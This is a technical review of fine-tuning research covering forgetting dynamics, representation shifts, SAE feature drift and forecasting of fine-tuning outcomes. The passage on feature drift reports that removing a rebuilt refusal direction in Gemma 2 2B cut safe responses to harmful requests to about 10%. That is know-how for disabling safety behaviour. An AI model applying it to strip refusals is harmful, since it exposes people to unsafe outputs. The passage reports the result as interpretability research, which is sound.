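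Luo and colleagues tracked suppression and erasure through the same training runs. They used an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, so they could tell exactly which rules a model had lost. The grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair. Four rounds produce a sequence of 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each with six interchangeable pairs, or synonyms, at every level. No two symbols shared a pair, so each valid sequence could come from only one tree of replacements.

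Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The loss did not explicitly penalize using the deleted rules.

In the generation test, the model wrote sequences, and a parser counted how often each level used a deleted rule. In the representation test, the researchers replaced one rule in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's representations of the two versions just before the last token. A similarity near 1 meant the model still treated the synonyms as equivalent. They also trained a linear probe to identify symbols written with kept rules and tested it on symbols written with deleted ones.

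Another test measured how well the model predicted the last token in three families of sequences:

| Family | Context uses | Last token follows | Early in fine-tuning | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept grammar | kept rules | kept rules | loss falls | loss approaches the optimum |
| Deleted grammar | deleted rules | deleted rules | loss rises | loss keeps rising |
| Deleted grammar in context | mostly deleted rules | kept rules | loss falls | loss rises |

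In the last family, the model stopped writing with deleted rules, but for a long time afterward it could still read them in a context and use them to predict what came next.

The share of deleted rules in the model's own output fell from one half to nearly zero, starting at the bottom level of the grammar. The time this took at level $\ell$ followed

$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2},$$

where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three kept rules, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below, and the top level takes 5.2 times as long as the bottom. The representations began to change only after orders of magnitude more steps. They did so at about the same time at each of the three levels tested, although the model had learned those levels one after another in pretraining.

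### A direct signal, then accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues explain the fast change by the size of the first gradient step. If the model's features stay fixed, this step is proportional to the difference between the old and new probabilities of the next token. At the bottom level, about six tokens could originally follow a given token, each with a probability of about 1/6. After the deletion, three of them have a probability of 1/3 and the others have zero. A rule at a higher level affects the next token through several further choices, which dilute the difference. Its typical size is

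$$\delta_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell}}-\frac{1}{m^{\ell}}\right)},$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols and $m$ is the original number of rules per symbol. If $m$ is much larger than $m_{\text{keep}}$, the second fraction hardly matters and $\delta_\ell$ shrinks as $m_{\text{keep}}^{-\ell/2}$. If the time needed is inversely proportional to this signal, the observed law follows.

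The derivation supports the law less strongly than the fit does. In the main experiment, $m$ was only twice $m_{\text{keep}}$, so the full formula predicts that the top level takes 3.8 times as long as the bottom, not 5.2. Luo and colleagues also say the argument is justified only for the bottom level. When they trained a version of the model with fixed features, its higher levels changed more slowly than in the real model. It is still an open problem why the law holds at the higher levels.

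They attribute the slow change to noise. After the model has stopped writing deleted rules, the average gradient no longer pushes their representations in any particular direction, but each batch of data still moves the weights a little. Adam, the optimiser they used, makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps, updates in a constant direction have moved a weight by about $\eta t$, while updates in random directions have moved it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To cover a distance $d$ therefore takes

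$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of training steps that suppression takes and quadruples the number that erasure takes. The measured curves followed both relationships at three learning rates, the largest ten times the smallest.

These laws suggest one reason lower learning rates can cause less forgetting even when the model learns the same amount. At half the rate, a model needs twice as many steps to move equally far in a steady direction, but over those steps noise moves it only about 71% as far. This fits the comparison by Rofin and colleagues, in which higher learning rates caused more forgetting at equal training loss.

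The slow decay might instead have come from the training loss pushing down deleted rules long after the model had stopped using them. Luo and colleagues tested this by dropping a token from the loss once its score was far enough below the highest-scoring token's. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

Two ways of controlling the weights changed the slow timescale but not the fast one. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, erased the representations sooner when it was strong enough to act before the noise did. It acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength, which is 100,000 steps when $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed the erasure.

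Lanzillotta and colleagues reached a matching result for weight decay using a different method. They proved that, late in training and under idealised conditions, the average representation of a forgotten image class shrinks at each step to $(1-\eta\lambda)$ times its previous size. With the same values, it would halve about every 69,000 steps.

### From the grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. They also compared the model's representations of French sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing its knowledge of French. Around the same time, French context became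 less useful for predicting English text.

The clearest evidence came from retraining the model on bilingual text. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, it recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 on, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. The French was therefore erased fairly early, after fine-tuning on about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the amount used in pretraining. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have less structure in common than English and French. In two Qwen coding models, fine-tuned to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, suppression and erasure had separate timescales only in some cases.

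The cause of the slow change is less certain in these language models, because Luo and colleagues tested the learning-rate laws only in the grammar. Weight decay can't explain the loss of French, since it would have taken about 167,000 steps to act at the settings used, and the results were similar without it. Noise may be the cause, but the English text may also have overwritten weights the model needed for French.

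The grammar also leaves out much of what happens in ordinary fine-tuning. Kept and deleted rules express the same symbols, so during fine-tuning the model keeps practicing most of what it learned in pretraining. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on mathematics may get no comparable practice in law. Deleting rules also teaches the model nothing new that could compete with what it already knows. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones, the model had to relearn parts of the grammar in stages, and it had to relearn more when the replaced level was lower.

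### When new facts hide old ones

Palit and colleagues studied fine-tuning that does teach new facts. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other attributes came from separate lists of answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from B's list. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though the fine-tuning data contained no facts about group A, before slowly declining again. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

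The collapse happens because the network represents similar questions, such as those about hometowns, in similar ways. Early in fine-tuning, the updates move all these representations in the same direction, toward the new answers, so the model favors those over A's answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift makes them harder to tell apart. In a simplified model of the network, training then reverses the shift, but only if the network has a normalization layer, which keeps the size of each representation fixed. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

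Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average shift from the transformer's output scores. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. The subtraction required no retraining, so it can't have retaught the model the old facts.

They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts about either invented people or real products. Recall of old facts fell in both cases but recovered only when the new facts were about invented people. In the model trained on products, they removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, which restored most of the missing facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The recovery may depend on whether a subject gives a clue to its answer, as a car's name can hint at a carmaker. But the two datasets also differed in other ways, and this part of the study covers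 only one model.

Higher learning rates deepened the collapse in the artificial setting, so some of the forgetting blamed on high learning rates may be reversible. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found traces of facts that a model could no longer give when asked. After the model was trained on repeated statements, the forgotten facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when first learned. When asked about forgotten facts, the model gave the newest fact instead 69% of the time.

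Other losses are harder to reverse. Xu and colleagues found that higher learning rates and repeated requests to remove data could damage a model so badly that brief retraining no longer restored it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, even when developers mix old data into fine-tuning.

### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

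A model may retain information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had answered incorrectly. The probe recovered the correct answer from the model's final layer 73.9% of the time.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a model uses the same information as a probe that separates true from false statements. It broke the probe into sparse autoencoder features and removed different groups of them from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe can therefore score well partly by using features that have little influence on the model's answers.

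Luo and colleagues' evidence goes further than a probe, because their model made better predictions by using deleted rules that appeared in its context. But when they gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, it still wrote nearly all of the second half with kept ones.

Retraining also became slower while the linear probe's accuracy was still close to 100%. Continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that suppression first. In the one run tested this way, the model at first relearned the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. The bottom level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch at every point tested, even when the probe could still decode its symbols almost perfectly.

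## Where fine-tuning changes the model, and whether those places matter

A probe tests for one kind of information at a time. Researchers can instead compare a model's internal activity as a whole before and after fine-tuning to find the layers or features that changed most. Experiments give little support for treating the largest change as the cause of whatever the model gained or lost.

### How far the representations move

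Huan and colleagues measured what they call a PCA shift, after principal component analysis. For a set of prompts, they took the representations at each layer $i$ and found the two directions along which these vary most. Let $m_{i,1}$ and $m_{i,2}$ be the average positions along those directions in the original model, and $m'_{i,1}$ and $m'_{i,2}$ the averages in the trained one. Over $L$ layers, the shift is

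$$d = \left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(m'_{i,1}-m_{i,1},\; m'_{i,2}-m_{i,2}\big)\right\rVert_2 .$$

The prompts form a cloud of points inside the model, and $d$ is the distance the cloud's centre has moved. If the centre moves 3 units in one direction and 4 in a perpendicular direction, $d$ is 5. The measure does not reflect changes in the cloud's shape, and movements in opposite directions at different layers cancel out.

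The table gives the shifts for the three models trained on mathematics and for the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, all measured from the same base model. The last column is the change in average score on the four non-reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | +7.6 |
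| SFT (think) | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | −24.5 |
| SFT (no-think) | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | −16.6 |
| Official, no-think mode | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 | about +24 |

The RL model's representations moved least on every group of inputs, and Huan and colleagues conclude that RL preserves general abilities by keeping representations stable. But on non-reasoning inputs, the think model's representations moved hardly any further than the RL model's, and its performance still fell sharply. The no-think model moved three times as far as the think model, but its performance fell less. The official model moved furthest and improved the most.

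The published models in the same survey follow a similar pattern. The RL models generally moved much less than the SFT models. But among the eight SFT models with both a shift and a Transferability Index, the size of the shift is only weakly correlated with the severity of the loss (rank correlation about 0.17). S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B both moved 7.5 units on non-reasoning inputs, yet their indices are −37% and −7%. The mismatch may arise partly because the index also depends on the gain in mathematics, and partly because the units of $d$ depend on how large a model's activations already were.

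Huan and colleagues also looked at which tokens the training had changed. Each trained model wrote an answer, and they checked how highly the base model ranked each token at that point. A token that both models rank first has a rank shift of zero. The average shift was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the no-think model. The RL model also had a lower KL divergence from the base model than the no-think model did, at 0.084 against 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.019 against 0.283 on IFEval.

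In an answer to a short word puzzle, 15 of the RL model's tokens had changed rank, compared with 390 of an SFT model's. In a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The RL model's changed tokens included "Now" and "add" in the puzzle and "formally" in the email, while "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" appeared throughout both of the SFT model's responses. These counts exaggerate the difference because the SFT model writes much more. The 158 tokens are at most about 5% of its email response. Still, the changed words are more informative than $d$ because they show that the SFT model deliberates over requests that don't need it.

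### Which layers change

A single distance doesn't show where in the network the change happened. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured changes layer by layer in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, the study of 24 task pairs mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, using two datasets per task.

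One of their measures concerns attention. At each token, an attention head distributes weights over that token and the earlier ones to determine how much information to take from each. The weights add up to one, so KL divergence can compare them before and after training. For an attention head $h$, the change is

$$C_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(w^{\text{old}}_h(x,t)\,\|\,w^{\text{new}}_h(x,t)\big)\Big],$$

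where $w_h(x,t)$ is the head's set of weights at position $t$ of a test text $x$. The average runs over the positions in each text and then over the texts. A head that used to split its attention evenly between two tokens and now gives one of them 90% scores 0.51 at that position. The score is highest when a head stops attending to tokens that it used to rely on.

Average changes ranged from about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but stayed between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models already have richer features and so need less adjustment. But they also trained the smaller Llama for more passes through most of the datasets, which could explain some of the difference.

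The layer-by-layer decoding used the logit lens, which feeds the representation at an intermediate layer straight into the model's output layer, skipping the remaining layers. The accuracy of the resulting prediction indicates how much of the answer is already available at that depth. Early layers gave poor predictions both before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement appeared in later layers. The lens can read only information already in the form the output layer expects, so a poor prediction doesn't show that the information is missing.

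To avoid that problem, Li and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of representations is arranged before and after training. A score of 1 means that the inputs keep the same relative positions. In all four models, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Part of this drop comes from what CKA measures, because the residual stream carries every earlier change into later layers. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version, the attention weights themselves also changed about twice as much in the final layer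 as in the early ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that training only the last layers, which change most in fine-tuning, worked less well than training all layers or a middle block. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and put LoRA adapters in selected blocks, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On grade-school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained a single inner block and 28% when they spread the adapters over all layers. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last block and 19% when they trained all layers. When they used ten blocks and tested how well the model recognised toxic text, accuracy peaked at 47.7% for the fifth block and fell to 38.2% for the last.

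The comparison with all-layer training somewhat favors the inner blocks, since it takes the best of several configurations. The poor results for the last block are harder to dismiss. Two of the study's other tests provide only weak evidence. In one, swapping blocks between the base and SFT versions of a model changed its MMLU score by 0.1 to 0.3 points, less than one standard error even on the full test of about 14,000 questions. In the other, training the middle layers preserved earlier abilities slightly better than training all layers, but the difference in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was only about 1%.

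### Which components a task depends on

Li and colleagues compared the layers that changed with the parts of the fine-tuned model that do the work. They located those parts with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates how much each connection in a network contributes to a task:

1. Describe the model as a graph. The nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs (feed-forward blocks that process each token separately) and the output. An edge from $u$ to $v$ is the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$.
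2. Run the model on a prompt, then on a corrupted copy without the key information. For sentiment, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a sometimes X film".
3. Measure performance, $\mathcal{L}$, as the score the model gives the correct answer minus the score of its best wrong answer.
4. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each node's input, which gives the effect of a small change in that input.
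5. Multiply the gradient by the difference that the corruption makes to each edge, then average over prompts.

In symbols, the importance of an edge is

$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot \Delta a_{u\to v}(x)\big]\Big|,$$

where $a_v$ is the input to $v$ and $\Delta a_{u\to v}$ is the difference in what $v$ receives from $u$. If performance rises by 2 for each unit of input and the corruption removes half a unit, the edge scores 1. The method avoids a separate run for every edge, but it assumes that effects grow in a straight line, which holds only for small changes.

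Li and colleagues therefore checked the 400 highest-scoring edges by replacing their signals with those from the corrupted run. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The selected edges matter more than average, but replacing random edges also did a lot of damage, so the rest of the network contributes substantially too.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly and were often largest in other layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its importance for the task.

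We should expect a mismatch between where the model changes and which components matter, because a component that already does what the task needs can be essential without changing at all. The measures also cover different parts of the model, since attention KL can't detect a change inside an MLP, and many of the important components are MLPs. The mismatch is still a problem for anyone trying to find the cause of a performance loss by looking for the layer that changed most.

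### When two tasks depend on the same components

The overlap between the model components that two tasks use might predict side effects better than the size of the change from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task, tested it on a task of a different type, and compared the change in performance with the share of components in the top edges that the two tasks had in common. They report that tasks with more overlap tended to lose more performance in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2.

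The published figures for the individual pairs don't bear this out. If every listed change is a loss, the Pearson correlations across the 24 pairs are as follows:

| Model | Correlation between overlap and loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.28 |

With 24 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero. Only Qwen2-0.5B's does, so for now the evidence that overlap predicts loss comes mainly from one small model. Fine-tuning only "generally" lowered performance on the other task, so some of the listed changes may be gains, which would alter the correlations.

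Overlap also can't show whether training on one task will help or hurt another. In GPT-2, SST-2 (film reviews) shares 37.25% of its important components with Yelp (business reviews) and 36.75% with CoQA (questions about a passage). Training on SST-2 improved performance on Yelp by 29% but changed performance on CoQA by 48%, apparently for the worse. The gradient formula given at the start implies the same limit.

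Li and colleagues also froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task, and tested it on the other. In all nine combinations they tried, across two models, the partly frozen model did between 2% and 84% better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the shared components therefore recovered part of the loss. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change, and they didn't freeze a random set of the same size for comparison. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the new task.

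Features can also overlap, which is one proposed cause of emergent misalignment. A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that training which strengthens one feature also strengthens neighbouring features in proportion to their similarity to it. If a harmful feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target feature, moving the representation one unit along the target's direction also moves it 0.3 units along the harmful one. This could happen even if nothing in the training data activated the harmful feature.

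### New features, or old ones used differently

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can show what kind of content has changed, provided the same SAE works on the model both before and after training. To test this, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied them to the chat versions. The share of variation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5 percentage points when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 or 3 when the model changed from base to chat. The old features therefore still describe the chat models fairly well, but transfer failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights.

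Galichin and colleagues tested whether the SAEs transfer only because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. They looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens whose representations had clearly changed (a cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the base and chat representations, so the SAE captured some of what was specific to the chat model. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones.

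Galichin and colleagues' main example is refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, a single direction controls whether the model refuses. This direction is the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They rebuilt it from 64 existing SAE features, chosen because they responded to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A direction built from the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model had much weaker effects, and the two sets shared only five features.

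This is good evidence that refusal relies partly on features that existed before chat training, but the model may also have learned something new. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one, which leaves about three quarters of the real direction's squared length unexplained. The rest could be other old features, or something the base model's SAE has no feature for.

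Feature drift also makes it harder to use the same SAE features to describe a model before and after fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps its SAEs frozen so that any change in a feature's activity must come from the language model. Freezing an SAE fixes each feature's direction, but the feature's meaning can still change. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the old name may no longer fit if fine-tuning makes the feature respond to different text.

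Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations from a base model and all its RL checkpoints together, so that it could also represent features that appeared during training. They define a feature's drift as the change in its average activation,

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0),$$

where $T$ is the last checkpoint. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with GRPO on mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problems.

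Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the base model without any training. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% reached after RL. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, while accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. So the features that changed most helped cause the measured gain, but most of that gain came from better formatting. Accuracy regardless of format did improve, from 30.0% to 40.8%, when RL continued for 2,000 more steps.

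Some studies do report new features. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models with SFT and RL on identical data and found that SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while RL made fewer changes. They also found a small set of features responsible for RL's gains on problems the base model had failed. Disabling these features harmed the RL model, and amplifying them improved the base model, which suggests that RL was using features the base model already had.

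The choice of tool can affect whether fine-tuning appears to repurpose existing features or create new ones. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models together, with a pair of directions for each concept, to separate shared features from model-specific ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used one to conclude that SFT repurposes shared features and suppresses some that only the base model used. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders allow only a few active features per token and tend to favor shared ones, so they can miss features that fine-tuning created. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) had already described conclusive evidence for repurposing as elusive.

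At least some directions survive all of post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these directions still steered the finished chat model.

### From a shift to a cause

A measured shift shows that training changed how the model processes the tested inputs, and it suggests where to look for an explanation. But it isn't proof of damage, since the official Qwen model had both a large shift and higher scores.

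A small shift doesn't rule out damage either. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) rotated a model's activations, which keeps the distances between them the same but changes the orientation that later layers receive. The effects on behaviour depended on the state of the model, so keeping the distances the same didn't guarantee that the model would work as before. CKA ignores rotations, so it would show no change. Timing can also mislead, since Luo and colleagues found that outputs changed long before representations did.

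To show that a shift caused a loss, researchers have to prevent or reverse the shift and check whether the model keeps or regains the ability. They also need to make an equally large change elsewhere, in case any change of that size would have the same effect. Du and colleagues' steering experiment comes close to this standard for a gain, because steering in random directions didn't have the same effect. Li and colleagues' freezing experiment lacks an equivalent control.

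*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) directly tested whether a shift in representations matters, using small models pretrained from different random seeds. Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse ($r = -0.40$), and the differences between good and bad models were concentrated in the layers up to the fifth. The researchers then fine-tuned four of the models again while pulling the representations at layer 5 toward their pretrained values. Two of the four generalised better, and the other two stayed near chance. Forgetting fell in only one model, where the error on the original task dropped from 435 to 183, and was unchanged in the other three. The shift at layer 5 was therefore probably part of the cause of forgetting in that one model.

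## Forecasting from performance: trial runs, small models and past results

Performance-based forecasts use scores, losses and the outcomes of other runs. They differ mainly in what a developer needs in advance: the first steps of the run, smaller models to train on the same data, statistics about the dataset, or a record of earlier runs.

A developer can forecast the loss at the end of a run by training for perhaps 100 steps and extrapolating the loss curve. The simplest method is to extend a straight line, but this soon becomes inaccurate because loss curves flatten out. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 in the first 100 steps, the line reaches zero at step 1,000. A better curve would fix that, but even a perfect forecast of the loss on mathematics problems wouldn't show whether the model will still answer law questions.

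Small models' results can help predict a large model's performance. In *ProxyLM*, Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024) predicted language models' scores on multilingual tasks from the scores of "proxy" models that take less compute to run. They report that this was up to 37 times faster than conventional evaluation, and the method also worked for languages missing from a model's pretraining. Researchers have also used weaker models' outcomes to forecast misalignment in stronger ones. But a small model's results can't show that a larger model will lose an ability the small one never had.

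Dataset statistics, such as length, repetition and the share of duplicates, take even less compute to measure. But using them to predict a score usually requires fitting a formula to past runs.

### TuneAhead

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) forecast a fine-tuned model's performance from dataset statistics, a trial run and past results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA more than 1,300 times and scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The training data came from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. To get varied results, they cut the datasets to between 500 and 25,000 examples, restricted some to certain subjects and corrupted up to 20% of the labels. They also varied the learning rate and batch size.

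They described each run with 24 features, chosen from more than 50 candidates:

- Fourteen features describe the dataset. They include its size, the length of its texts, near-duplicates, repeated phrases, the share of examples whose meaning lies far from the rest, and the original model's perplexity on it.
- Ten features come from a 100-step trial run. They include the starting loss, how fast and how steadily it falls, the size and consistency of the gradients, how far the weights move, and the drop in score on a small test outside the training domain.

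About half of TuneAhead's trial-run features are internal measures, taken from gradients, weights or activations. TuneAhead combines these with performance measures, and its published results don't show how well it would forecast from losses and scores alone.

The predictor is a set of boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the duplicate rate is above one half, and returns a number. The first tree makes a rough forecast, and each later tree predicts the remaining error. The final forecast is the sum of the outputs of up to 140 small trees.

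Luo, Long and colleagues kept 370 runs for testing. The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which weights large errors more heavily.

| Forecast based on | RMSE, points | Within 3 points of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of the loss | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Original model's perplexity on the data | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| 14 dataset features | 3.50 | 49.3% |
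| 10 trial-run features | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Slope of the trial run's loss | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| Small models' scores (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| All 24 features (TuneAhead) | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The slope of the loss alone predicted as well as all ten trial-run features together. Adding the dataset features to the trial run more than halved the error, so the two sources must contain different information. Doubling the trial to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within 2 points only from 82.5% to 82.8%, while the average time rose from 7.8 to 12.1 minutes. ProxyLM came second using models with only 135 to 560 million parameters, so it is useful when even 100 steps of the large model take a lot of compute.

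TuneAhead also estimates how much each feature contributed to a forecast. For one run, it predicted a score of 21.2% (the actual score was 20.2%) and pointed to an unstable loss and many duplicates and outliers. Luo, Long and colleagues then lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser's settings and removed duplicates and outliers, and the score rose to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which ones helped. Their published warning levels are also hard to reuse, because they define loss stability as the variance of the loss, which should be low in a steady run, but treat a low value as a sign of instability.

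### Why the fit looks so good

TuneAhead's forecasts have an $R^2$ of 0.99, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\text{variance of the true scores}}.$$

The same error therefore gives a higher $R^2$ when the true scores are more spread out. Loss extrapolation had an $R^2$ of 0.81 despite an error of 7.43 points, which implies that the true scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and 56% of the test runs scored 50% or less. The pool evidently included many badly broken models, and a forecast can explain most of the variance just by separating those from the working ones.

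Choosing among sensible recipes is harder. If the recipes' scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and the error stayed at 1.47, $R^2$ would be $1 - 2.16/9 = 0.76$. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be 0.46.

Luo, Long and colleagues split the runs at random, which probably also made their predictor look more accurate. Many of the datasets were altered versions of the same few sources, so the predictor had probably trained on datasets very similar to those it was tested on. Holding out every version of one source would give a better estimate of the error on new data.

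The target was also an average over three random seeds, but a developer releases one model. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast error of 1.47 against the average would rise to about 2.2 against a single run.

The errors were larger on other models. With 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TuneAhead's error was 5.02 points, against 6.76 for ProxyLM. With 450 runs of Qwen2-0.5B, the errors were 3.75 and 4.00. Luo, Long and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the smaller number of past runs. They trained a new predictor for each model, so these results don't show that a predictor built for one model works on another. The paper reports an $R^2$ of 0.86 for both methods on Llama, which can't be right if they were tested on the same runs, because the method with the larger error must have the lower $R^2$.

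TuneAhead's lead over ProxyLM also depends on the test. Its error was 30% lower on MMLU and 15% lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but only 3% lower on summarising conversations.

### Deciding which runs to start

A developer can set a threshold and run only the candidates forecast to reach it. Luo, Long and colleagues report the first four columns below. The last column is calculated from them as the success rate times the share of successes kept, divided by the share of runs sent forward.

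| Threshold | Runs that would succeed | Runs sent forward | Successes kept | Sent runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 96.0% | 97% |
| 55% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 94.5% | about 100% |
| 60% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 91.3% | about 100% |
| 65% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 88.0% | 95% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 84.0% | 28% |

At 55%, the successes kept make up $0.945 \times 38.2 = 36.1\%$ of all runs. The share sent forward is also 36.1%, so nearly every run sent forward succeeds. At 70%, the successes kept make up only $0.84 \times 2.9 = 2.4\%$ of all runs, while 8.8% are sent forward. A pool of 370 runs would therefore require about 33 full runs to get 9 successes.

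The method fails at 70% because about 16% of all runs score between 65% and 70%. Many of them fall just short, so an error of only a point or two can lead the method to pass them. The 70% threshold also saves the most compute, 86.2% compared with 58.4% at the 55% threshold, so someone who looked only at the savings would choose the threshold with the least reliable decisions. Even at 70%, a run the method sends forward is almost ten times as likely to succeed as one picked at random.

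"Success" here means reaching a fixed score, whether or not the model improved. A run that ends at 56% passes the 55% threshold even if the original model scored higher. A developer worried about forgetting should set the threshold relative to the original model's score.

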